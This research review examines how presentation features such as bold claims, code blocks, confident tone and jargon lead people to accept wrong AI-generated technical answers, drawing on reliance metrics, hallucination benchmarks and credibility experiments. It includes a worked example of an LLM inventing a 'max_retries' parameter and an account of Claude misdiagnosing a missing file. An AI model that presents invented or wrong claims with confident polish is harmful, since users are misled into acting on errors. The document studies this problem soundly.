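# Which presentation features make people trust wrong AI-generated technical content

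## Wrong technical answers, presentation and reliance

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that write answers, explanations and code in response to requests. Programmers now ask them many of the questions they once took to a manual or a colleague, such as what a function does, which arguments it takes or why a program fails. Some of the answers are wrong, but they are usually presented in the same orderly form as the correct ones. Such errors are commonly called hallucinations, which Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) define in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* as output that is factually incorrect yet appears plausible. Whether readers accept a plausible error depends partly on what they already know and partly on how the answer looks.

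### One wrong answer, taken apart

Take a developer who uses Requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages. The library's application programming interface (API), the set of calls through which one program uses another, includes a function called `requests.get`. The developer believes, correctly, that this function makes one attempt and raises an error if the connection fails, and has therefore written a short loop that tries again. The developer asks an LLM whether the loop is necessary. The reply opens with a bold "No, retries are built in", goes on to a sentence about three automatic attempts, and ends with a code block:

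```python
# Retries are automatic; raise the limit if needed
response = requests.get(url, max_retries=5)
```

`requests.get` has no `max_retries` parameter. The line looks right largely because a lower-level object in the library does have a `max_retries` setting, which defaults to zero. A developer who pastes the line gets an error message at once. It is worse if the developer believes the bold sentence, ignores the parameter and deletes the loop, because the program then runs until the first dropped connection.

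The technical claims in the reply are that `get` retries up to three times by default and that it accepts `max_retries`. A presentation feature is anything that someone could change without changing those claims, such as the bold line, the shaded code block, the certain tone or the length. Both the false claims and the true answer could be written in this tidy layout or in one hesitant, unformatted sentence. A presentation feature is a credibility cue when readers take it as a sign that the content is believable, whether or not the sign is reliable. Psychologists have several theories of why readers do this.

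Presentation and content are hard to separate. Suppose the reply also explained how the library resends a request through its pool of open connections. The explanation would make the reply longer and more expert-looking, but it would also add claims that a knowledgeable reader could check and find false. A link to the manual is only a cue unless the reader opens it and uses it as evidence. A code block is likewise part of the layout, but it also contains code the reader can run. This overlap complicates experiments. If one group sees a bare answer and another sees the answer with an explanation, a difference in acceptance could come from the explanation's appearance or its content. To tell which, the experimenter needs a further condition, such as an explanation of equal length that contains no information.

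### Belief, behaviour and confidence

Credibility is a reader's judgement of a source or message. It combines perceived expertise (the source seems to know the subject) and perceived trustworthiness (it seems honest). Trust is the reader's belief that an answer or its source is right, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is acting on the answer, here by pasting the line or deleting the loop.

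*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures trust separately from behaviour by having participants rate their trust in an AI assistant after every problem. The ratings predicted what participants did next. Medical doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But people don't always act according to their trust. A developer with a deadline may paste a line they doubt, and one who trusts the assistant may still run the tests out of habit.

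Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. A reader who avoids both shows appropriate reliance, which the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are in fact right. Srinivasan and Thomason built two simulated assistants that make the definition concrete. For the calibrated assistant, a program drew a confidence between 50% and 95% for each problem and then made the answer correct with exactly that probability, so that about four in five of the answers labelled 80% were right. For the overconfident assistant, the program displayed the confidence it had drawn but made the answer correct with a lower probability. Good calibration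 does not guarantee much help with individual answers. An assistant that labelled every one of a hundred answers "80%" and got eighty right would be perfectly calibrated, and its readers would have no idea which twenty to reject. (Calibrated trust, a term that Ryser and colleagues take from older work on automation, is a property of the person: it means relying on a system about as much as its performance deserves.)

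### Accepting more and discriminating better

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader sees 100 answers from an LLM, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. When the answers are presented plainly, the reader can't tell right from wrong and accepts 60% of each kind. Two redesigns change the presentation without changing any technical claims. One adds headings and neater code blocks. The other puts each parameter on its own line, which prompts the reader to look up the parameter names.

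| Version | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 60 | 56 |
| Neater layout | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) | 75 | 65 |
| Parameters set out for checking | 72 (90%) | 3 (15%) | 75 | 89 |

The neater layout raises acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by 15 percentage points, so the reader is no better at telling them apart. Setting out the parameters for checking widens the gap between the two acceptance rates from zero to 75 points. In signal detection theory, the first effect is a shift in criterion and the second is a gain in sensitivity.

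A trust rating cannot distinguish the two redesigns. Suppose the reader rates each accepted answer 5 out of 7 and each rejected answer 2. The plain version averages 3.8, and both redesigns average 4.25 because the reader accepts 75 answers under each. A designer who looked only at the ratings would call the redesigns equally successful, even though one led the reader to put three more wrong answers into code and the other kept nine out.

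Overall accuracy is a better guide, but it can mislead too. The neater layout raises correct decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) from 56 to 65 without helping the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because most of the answers are right and the reader accepts more of them. Accepting every answer would give 80 correct decisions. If 80 of the answers were wrong and 20 right, the same layout with the same acceptance rates would lower correct decisions from 44 to 35. A feature that only makes people more accepting will therefore look helpful in an experiment with a mostly accurate AI and harmful in one with a mostly inaccurate AI. It is safer to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes past research that did so.

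### The harmful switch rate

The developer with the retry loop had more to lose than someone with no opinion, because they were right to begin with. Replacing one's own correct answer with the AI's wrong one is a harmful switch. Take only the cases in which the reader starts out right and the AI is wrong. If S is the number of those cases in which the reader adopts the AI's answer, and K the number in which the reader does not, then

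**harmful switch rate = S / (S + K)**

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the name relative positive self-reliance for the complementary quantity, K / (S + K), so the harmful switch rate is one minus that figure.

The percentage of harmful switches depends on the denominator. Suppose the reader in the example had started with the right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and that 9 of the 15 wrong answers they accept under the neater layout come from those 12 cases. The harmful switch rate is then 9 out of 12, or 75%. Those 9 cases are also 45% of the wrong answers and 9% of all the answers.

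Published measures differ in this way. Srinivasan and Thomason compute over-reliance from cases in which the person first disagrees with a wrong AI. Their science questions had two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI was right, and over-reliance equals the harmful switch rate. Their diagnosis task had four options, and a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another also counted as over-relying, so the 26% for high-trust doctors is not strictly a rate of harmful switches. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) has a similarly wide denominator, since it credits people for refusing advice that would merely have failed to improve their answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report 1.7% over-reliance among expert trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*, but that figure can't be compared with the doctors' 26% without first checking what each is a percentage of.

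An experimenter needs to know what the person thought beforehand to compute these switching measures. Gor and colleagues had each team settle on an answer before the AI suggestions appeared, then compared it with the team's final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that final agreement with the AI is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the advice changed anything. For example, a developer who already believed that `get` retries would agree with the wrong reply without having changed their mind.

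For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who would set a timeout of 10 seconds, reads a recommendation of 30 and settles on 25 has a weight of advice of 0.75. A drawback of these two-stage designs is that they make people commit to a view they might never have formed at work. Harmful switches could be rarer in the laboratory for that reason. They could also be more common there, if people at work don't ask about what they already know.

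### How often current models err, and how

Error rates depend heavily on the question and on whether the model has access to documentation. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on three Python libraries whose functions change between releases, without tools and with extended reasoning switched off. It classified each wrong function name or parameter by checking a record of what existed in each version. In one task, models had to list from memory the parameters of PyTorch functions whose parameter lists had changed (PyTorch is a machine-learning library). Of the parameters that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, produced, 6.5% had never appeared in any recorded version of the function and 6.3% belonged to a different version from the one requested. For GPT-4.1, a year older, the figures were 27.0% and 11.5%.

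Models did better when completing a call inside real code, with rates of 2.5% and 1.5% for GPT-5.5. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models in this setting write only the parameters they are most confident about. Some of the unrecorded parameters may be valid, since certain functions accept arguments missing from their official signature. Stating the library version in the prompt did not measurably help, but describing the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

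Invented names like `max_retries` are the errors a reader is most likely to catch, because the program stops. Invented package names are an exception, because an attacker can register one and put malware behind it, and then the installation succeeds. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages in their output did not exist.

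Outdated usage is harder to spot because the code was once correct and still matches old tutorials. Among cases where models failed to adopt an API change, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) attributes 16.4% to the old usage alone and 12.3% to code that mixed old and new calls.

Generated code can also run but do the wrong thing. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) distinguishes inventing a nonexistent name from misuse, choosing a real method or constant that is wrong for the context. Misuse is at least as common in the PyTorch results. When GPT-5.5 had to choose among functions that differ between versions, it picked a real but wrong one 5.1% of the time and an unrecorded one 3.7% of the time. A familiar function that still exists will pass automatic checks, as Cipollone and colleagues note, and it gives neither the model nor the developer a reason to look things up.

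Newer models also get factual questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of recall in six fields including software engineering. The test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so everyday error rates should be lower. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. This rate matters to readers nearly as much as accuracy, because a refusal gives them nothing false to accept.

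Most of these tests concern code or short facts, while the developer's mistake in the example came from a sentence of prose. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measures the accuracy of such sentences in the full record of one software project that Anthropic's Claude wrote at a developer's direction. It covers concluding paragraphs, bold takeaways and summary tables, the parts of each response that a person would probably read most closely. Statements of fact were accurate 94.3% of the time, explanations of how existing code worked 91.1%, and diagnoses of a fault 89.3%. Between 22% and 23% of responses contained at least one error of these kinds. Two LLMs scored the statements, and a human check of about 400 verdicts agreed with nearly all of them, but the results come from only one project and one family of models.

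One of the wrong diagnoses resembles the retry answer. The developer could not find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude said the file was in its own tool environment, which the developer's environment could not access. Soon afterwards, Claude ran the same command from its own environment and got the same "file not found" error. The file had never existed, because an unrelated outage had caused every attempt to create it to fail.

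## Theories of why appearance affects belief

A developer who doesn't know a library can't tell from the sentence "retries are built in" that it is false. Until they check, they have little to go on except the look and tone of the reply. Psychologists and communication researchers have several explanations of how these affect belief. Most are older than LLMs and concern web pages, persuasion or human advisers, so applying them to AI answers takes some extrapolation.

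### Noticing, interpreting and rules of thumb

In *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (2003), Fogg proposed that an element of a web page affects credibility only if the reader notices it (prominence) and then judges it good or bad (interpretation). The effect is the product of the two, so an element that nobody notices has no effect. Fogg used the theory to reconcile two studies of privacy policies. In one, a telephone survey, a site's privacy policy emerged as a key element of credibility. In the other, participants visiting real sites almost never noticed the policy, and it had virtually no effect.

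In the retry answer, the bold "No" is hard to miss, but readers can easily overlook the lack of a link to the manual, even developers who would count it against the answer if asked. The theory therefore predicts that the bold line will affect belief and the missing link won't. Interpretation depends on the reader's knowledge, assumptions and situation. A beginner may find `max_retries=5` reassuringly specific, while someone who knows the function well finds it odd. Fogg concedes that the theory may look like organised common sense. A bigger problem is that it can fit almost any result after the fact, unless the experimenter separately measures what people noticed and how they interpreted it.

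*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) adds a step between noticing a feature and believing the content. The feature acts as a cue that triggers a heuristic (a rule of thumb already in the reader's memory), and the heuristic yields a quick estimate of quality. For example, a long message can trigger the rule "length implies strength" before anyone has read it. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, the four kinds of digital media capability that supply these cues. A cue triggers a rule only if the reader sees the cue, has the rule readily in mind and finds it relevant to the question.

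Several of Sundar's heuristics could apply to a wrong technical answer. Under the authority heuristic, a mention of the official documentation makes the claim more believable. The machine heuristic is the assumption that a computer is objective. In an experiment by Sundar and Nass, people rated identical news stories higher when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. A chatty, humanlike interface should weaken the assumption of objectivity, but it may increase trust by making readers feel that someone is there.

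Sundar acknowledges that one capability can trigger several heuristics, some favourable and some not. Flashy features may seem "cool" to one reader and lacking in substance to another. The model is therefore more useful for listing possible effects than for predicting which will be strongest.

### How much effort the reader makes

Dual-process theories distinguish quick judgement by rules of thumb from slower study of the content. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people can come to believe something by a peripheral route, through cues such as an attractive source, or by a central route, through the arguments. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In both models, people study the content when they are motivated and able to.

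*Information Triage*, a dissertation proposal on web credibility, takes its main prediction from the researchers Wathen and Burkell: people who badly need information will overlook weak surface cues, while casual readers will be more influenced by them. A developer repairing a payment system would therefore be expected to check the `max_retries` parameter carefully, while someone reading out of curiosity may accept it. But even a beginner with a lot at stake may be unable to judge the parameter and may rely on the layout instead.

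Wathen and Burkell also proposed, without testing the idea, that readers judge a website in stages, starting with its appearance, and leave as soon as it fails one. Nearly all of an LLM's answers would pass the appearance stage, so it would filter out few of the wrong ones.

One of Fogg's examples contradicts the main prediction. In a 1999 experiment for a Stanford undergraduate thesis, typing errors damaged a page's credibility more when readers needed the information more critically. Fogg attributes this to involved readers noticing more. The two views are compatible if careful readers treat typing errors as evidence of a careless writer. Sundar allows for this, since heuristics can also guide close reading. But the theories still differ on how higher stakes change the influence of presentation, and one student thesis is not enough evidence to decide between them.

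### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists influences on fluency that are unrelated to content, including the contrast between text and background, the font and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. According to the theory, people feel that information is easy to take in, overlook the cause and treat the ease as a sign that the information is true.

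*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. The study showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about half a standard deviation for repeating a statement.

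Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, studied needlessly long words. In the first of five experiments, 71 Stanford students read an extract from an application essay and decided whether to admit the applicant. In some copies, Oppenheimer had replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission), ratings averaged 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for a version with a third of the replacements and −2.1 for the full version. This evidence is weaker than reported, because the printed test statistic for the three-way comparison, F(2, 70) = 2.46, gives a p-value of about 0.09, not p < 0.05 as printed. The correlation between complexity and rating is significant at p < 0.05.

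In the second experiment, students rated the intelligence of the author of a passage by Descartes. Those who read the simpler of two translations gave ratings 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. Knowing that the author was Descartes raised ratings by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice the effect of the simpler wording.

The last two experiments changed only the print. A hard-to-read font lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. But in the other experiment, which had only 27 participants, the rating rose from 4.0 to 5.0 when the text was faint because the printer was low on toner. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers who can see an irrelevant cause for the difficulty overcorrect for it when judging the author. All five experiments measured opinions of the author, and a reader can think a writer is clever without believing a particular claim.

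Fluency theory predicts that short words and a clean layout will make a wrong technical answer feel truer. Repetition should have a stronger effect. The retry answer makes its false claim three times, in the bold line, the next sentence and the code comment. Prior knowledge may not protect the reader. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) recounts Fazio and colleagues' finding that repetition makes people more receptive to a claim even when they have the knowledge to judge it.

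Several fluency claims have done badly in replications:

- **Colour contrast.** Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of contrast on judged truth in two online studies, although participants did read the high-contrast statements faster. They were following up a 2008 experiment, not repeating the 1999 one, but their meta-analysis also suggests that the colour effect is less robust than researchers had thought.
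- **Hard-to-read fonts as a prompt to think.** In a 2007 experiment, 40 Princeton students solved more of three trick maths problems in a poor font (2.45 against 1.90). Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across more than 7,000 people, the averages were 1.42 with the poor font and 1.43 with the normal one. A similar claim about logic puzzles also failed: FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online record of replications, gives an effect of −0.03 standard deviations against an original 0.64.
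- **Concrete wording.** A 2010 experiment found that people believed "the poet C. Dickens wrote the play" more readily than "the play is by the poet C. Dickens". Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019), repeated it with about five times as many people, in person and again online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, compared with 0.48 in the original.

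People agree more with "A is more than B" than with "B is less than A". This wording effect has held up better, although FORRT's *Less is more?* classes the replication as mixed overall. The font results matter most for design, because they give no reason to expect developers to check an AI answer more carefully if it looks uglier.

### The confidence heuristic

People also tend to assume that a confident adviser knows more than a hesitant one, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works well enough when advisers are honest and have some sense of their own limits. A colleague who has used Requests for years will say flatly that `get` doesn't retry, while one who is guessing will say "I think it might".

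Confident writing can also be a sign of reliable research. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (2024) compares the wording of published studies with the outcomes of 299 replications. Studies that replicated tended to use confident, detailed and transparent language, even after allowing for many other characteristics of the articles.

The heuristic of believing whoever sounds surer fails when an adviser sounds equally sure of everything. If people use it, they should believe the flat "No" in the retry answer more than "I don't think so". Experiments on stated confidence can test this directly. The heuristic could also lead a developer who is right but only fairly sure to accept a wrong reply that sounds certain.

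### Polish as evidence

Judging content by its appearance can be rational. *Information Triage* gives the example of early printing, which cost so much that a book's existence in print implied it was valuable and credible. In the published peer reviews of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026), one reviewer similarly argues that fluency, or ease of processing, goes along with good reasons to believe something, such as coherence and agreement with what one knows. On this argument, the mistake is to count ease that comes from an irrelevant source such as the font.

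Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should count:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, before the reader considers the cue. The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers that have the cue divided by the share of wrong answers that have it.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers on a programming forum are right (all numbers here are invented). Polishing takes effort, and people who know the subject make that effort more often, so 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones are polished. That gives 42 polished answers that are right and 8 that are wrong. A polished answer therefore has an 84% chance of being right, compared with 60% for answers overall, so readers of this forum have good reason to treat polish as evidence of correctness.

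An LLM can polish any answer at almost no cost. Say it does so for 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.02, and the polish carries almost no information. A reader who brings the old ratio of 3.5 from the forum will be overconfident:

| Source | Answers that are right | Likelihood ratio of polish | Polished answers that are right | What a reader using 3.5 believes |
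|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 60% | 3.5 | 84% | 84% |
| LLM | 60% | 1.02 | 60.5% | 84% |
| More accurate LLM | 95% | 1.02 | 95.1% | 98.5% |

The error grows if the reader counts several cues as independent evidence. Suppose a confident tone and a detailed explanation each had a likelihood ratio of 2 among human authors. A reader who multiplies these by the 3.5 for polish gets 3.5 × 2 × 2 = 14, and becomes 95% confident in an answer from the 60%-accurate LLM. But all three cues may come from the same writing style, which the model uses whether or not the answer is right.

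Polish can also tip someone into a harmful switch. In a simple example with two possible answers, the LLM is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. A developer who is 80% sure that the loop is necessary has odds of 4 to 1. The LLM's disagreement divides these by 9, which leaves a 31% chance that the developer is right. Switching is then sensible, even though it will sometimes be harmful. Some harmful switches would therefore occur whatever the presentation, so an experimenter has to compare presentations of the same wrong answer to measure the effect of presentation. A developer who is 95% sure still has a 68% chance of being right after the disagreement and should keep the loop. If that developer also treats polish as 3.5 to 1 evidence for the LLM's answer, the figure falls to 38% and the developer removes the loop.

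### More accurate models and rarer errors

Trust in polished answers is more justified when the LLM is more accurate, as the last row of the table shows. The reader who overrates polish is 23.5 percentage points too confident in the weaker LLM but only 3.4 points too confident in the stronger one, even though the reader's reasoning is no better.

Checking is also less worthwhile when answers are more accurate. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 40 minutes. If 40% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 12.8 minutes, so the reader should check every answer. If 5% are wrong, it saves only 1.6 minutes, less than the check takes. Out of 100 answers, the reader therefore accepts 8 of the weaker LLM's 40 errors and all 5 of the stronger one's. The reader is better off with the stronger model, but the share of wrong answers they accept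 has risen from 20% to 100%. A high rate of over-reliance on a very accurate system can therefore result from a reasonable decision about time. Where an error could destroy data or injure someone, checking is worthwhile by the same arithmetic even at 95% accuracy.

The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because obvious ones are easier for model developers and automatic tools to remove. Cipollone and colleagues' PyTorch results fit this. Invented parameters and parameters borrowed from another version both became rarer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, but the borrowed ones rose from 30% to 49% of the two kinds combined. An old tutorial may seem to confirm a borrowed parameter.

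### Where the predictions differ

The theories agree that presentation can make a wrong answer more believable. They differ about when it will:

| Situation | One prediction | A conflicting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are higher | Dual-process: surface cues matter less, because readers study the content | Prominence-interpretation: flaws such as typing errors matter more, because readers notice more of them |
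| The answer is longer and more technical but contains no new information | Length and expertise heuristics: belief rises | Fluency: belief falls if the text is harder to read |
| Readers don't notice the feature | Prominence-interpretation: it has no effect | Fluency: it can still have an effect, and noticing it may cancel or reverse the effect |
| Readers already know the right answer | Dual-process: they can judge the content, so presentation matters little | Fluency: an easy or repeated false claim still gains belief |

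On the rational account, people who keep finding errors in polished AI answers should also gradually stop treating polish as evidence of accuracy. *The differential effects of fluency* partly supports this. Participants could learn to associate ease of reading with falsehood, but this was harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour. What they learned from colour did not carry over to repetition. A developer who has become wary of tidy formatting might therefore still believe a false claim that appears three times in one reply. This learning also depends on finding errors, which happens less often as errors become rarer.

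The rational account also predicts that when human authors' polish reflects their knowledge, judging answers by polish helps readers accept right ones and reject wrong ones. When an LLM polishes everything, the same habit should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

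## Studies of web pages and scientific-looking text

Since at least the late 1990s, researchers have studied how the look of a web page affects its credibility. They have mostly used whole websites and popular science, not technical answers, and have usually asked participants for ratings instead of recording whether they accepted a particular false claim.

### What readers mentioned

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) recruited 2,684 people through charities, which received $5 for each participant. The study used 100 live websites in ten subject areas, such as health, finance and travel. Each person visited two randomly chosen sites on the same subject, picked the more credible one and could comment on each. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled disagreements. A comment could count under several topics.

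The most common topic was what the team called "design look", which covers layout, typography, images and colours. It came up in 46.1% of comments, compared with 28.5% for the structure of the information and 14.3% for its accuracy. Comments about design could be favourable or unfavourable. One participant preferred a "soothing green" site to a "jarring purple" one, and admitted that this was superficial.

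Only 3.6% of comments described a test of the site, such as looking up a disease the participant knew about. People tested more when testing was easy. Tests appeared in 13.8% of comments about search engines, where anyone can type in a query, and 0.5% of comments about finance sites, where participants had no accounts to try out.

### Experts on the same sites

In *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) asked eight health experts and seven finance experts to compare the ten sites in their field in pairs and then rank all ten. The health experts mentioned design look in 7.6% of their comments, while consumers mentioned it in 41.8% of their comments on the same sites. For the finance sites, the figures were 16.4% for experts and 54.6% for consumers.

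The health experts wrote most about the organisation's reputation (43.9%) and whether the site cited its sources (25.8%). The finance experts wrote about the amount of information (40.3%), the company's motives (35.8%) and bias (29.9%). When they mentioned design, it was mostly to criticise a flashy site. Consumers were more likely to treat design as evidence about the content. One wrote of the brokerage Schwab, "Content appears accurate, due in part to smart design."

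Even so, consumers and experts ranked the sites similarly. The rank correlation, calculated from the published rankings, is 0.86 for health sites and 0.82 for finance sites, where 1 would mean identical orders. The largest disagreement was over ShareBuilder, an investment site that consumers ranked third and experts ranked seventh. Consumers liked its readable text and its picture of a smiling man, while experts objected that it presented only one style of investing.

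One explanation is that judging by looks worked fairly well in 2002 because well-run organisations tended to have better websites, just as polish was a sign of knowledge on the programming forum in the earlier example. Another is that we can't tell from the comments what decided people's choices. The experts' ranking may also have been wrong, since Stanford and colleagues assumed that experts were the better judges and did not check the sites' facts.

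Besides knowing more, the experts had more reason than the consumers to look closely. They took part under their own names, knew that a consumer organisation was involved, and received $100 each, with another $100 for charity. *Please advise* studied people who had used online advice about health or money, and found that what made them trust a site resembled the experts' criteria. So part of the gap between experts and consumers may come from how much the consumers cared about the answer.

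### Comments and beliefs

A comment shows what someone noticed and thought worth writing down, which may not be what changed their belief. Fogg and colleagues acknowledge the difference, although they think the comments largely reflect what people noticed. In terms of prominence-interpretation theory, the study measured prominence. A participant may also have chosen a site for one reason and then looked for another to write down. One consumer who preferred the health site InteliHealth to the Mayo Clinic's wrote, "I cannot really say why", and then suggested the page setup or the colours.

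Comments can also leave out real influences. Only 3.7% mentioned whether the information was clear, and Fogg and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to admit they hadn't understood something.

A designer's blog post from 2004, Bokardo's *How does Web Credibility Relate to Web Design?*, objects that people who have only glanced at a site can say little about anything except its appearance, and that the study did not report which sites participants already knew. Fogg and colleagues concede part of this. They expected more motivated readers to depend less on design, though not to ignore it. They also warn that design look may have come first partly because it was the broadest category. The 46.1% therefore suggests that people readily notice a site's appearance, not that appearance decided that share of their judgements.

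### Appearance without content

Robins and Holmes (2008) ran a more direct test by keeping the content the same and changing the design. *The Goldilocks zone* (Wobbrock, Hattatoglu and colleagues, 2021) reports that content with a "higher aesthetic treatment" seemed more credible in their study. This supports what the Stanford comments suggested, but leaves open whether better-looking design also makes readers more likely to miss errors.

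Wobbrock and colleagues tested pages with no real content. In their first experiment, 31 undergraduates each saw 24 imitation news pages with blurred pictures and videos. The text was "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler. A program varied the number of words and pictures, the type size and the density of links. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would believe an article that looked like this if it had real content.

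Pages with a video scored higher, even though the students soon stopped playing the videos. Pages with three or six pictures scored higher than pages with none, and the largest type lowered ratings. Word count had no detectable effect by itself, but pictures mattered most on the shortest pages. Link density had no detectable effect either. This is weak evidence against the idea that many links alone make text look well supported, although these students knew the links were dead.

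The second study used 200 real articles, half from five mainstream outlets, such as the *New York Times*, and half from 13 satirical or unreliable ones. The researchers removed names, logos and advertisements, and scrolled the articles past 30 students at 5,600 words a minute, about 20 times normal reading speed. Longer articles looked more credible, up to a point, and length helped most when picture density was moderate.

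Wobbrock and colleagues conclude that articles look most credible when length, pictures and type are in balance, which is the "Goldilocks zone" of the title. The evidence that too little of these features lowers credibility is stronger than the evidence that too much does. In the first experiment, pages with six pictures did not score detectably lower than pages with three. The second study is correlational because it used existing articles unaltered, so long articles may have shared other visual features that made them look credible.

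The students gave the mainstream articles higher ratings on average without being able to read them, so appearance alone carried some information about which outlets were reliable. But it was far from dependable, since some satirical and unreliable outlets looked more credible than some mainstream ones.

### Equations, brain science and charts

Readers may also take irrelevant technical material as a sign of expertise. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 people with postgraduate degrees. They read summaries of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one summary, chosen at random. It contained an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects", taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times,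 and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either summary.

The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the summary with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

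This is a single experiment, and the added sentence changed the content as well as the appearance, as any added explanation does. It claimed that the researchers had developed a model, so some readers may have given credit for the extra work rather than for the look of the equation. A version that mentioned the model without the equation would have separated the two effects.

Researchers have tested neuroscience language much more. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Some versions also attributed the finding to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to the explanation. Novices and students taking a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with this addition, but neuroscience experts did not.

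In the same year, McCabe and Castel reported that a picture of a brain made readers agree more with a news article. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on that result but could not reproduce it reliably. They ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using the original article, which claimed that brain scans can detect lies. When they combined their data with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study.

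Michael and colleagues then repeated the experiment on wording five times, and that effect did replicate. Irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction with bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The team suggests that the picture adds little because the article already contains neuroscience language. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues that fits this suggestion. Irrelevant neuroscience text improved people's ratings of an explanation, and adding a brain image improved them no further.

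Whether the wording also makes good and bad explanations harder to tell apart is less clear. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, report ratings that 887 biology and biochemistry students gave in lectures between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version of a single explanation, from −2 to 2:

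| Version | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without irrelevant neuroscience | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| With irrelevant neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The added jargon hardly helped the bad explanation but hurt the good one, so the gap between them shrank by three quarters. The jargon seems to have put these students off instead of impressing them. The table covers only one topic, though, and the results varied a good deal from year to year.

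Väth and colleagues followed this with a preregistered online study of 430 people and 18 topics. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised the ratings given by people with little expertise and lowered those given by people with the most. It had no detectable effect on the gap in ratings between good and bad explanations, so it seems to make non-experts more accepting of both. The gap was small, with good explanations averaging 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Even some experts gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the finding.

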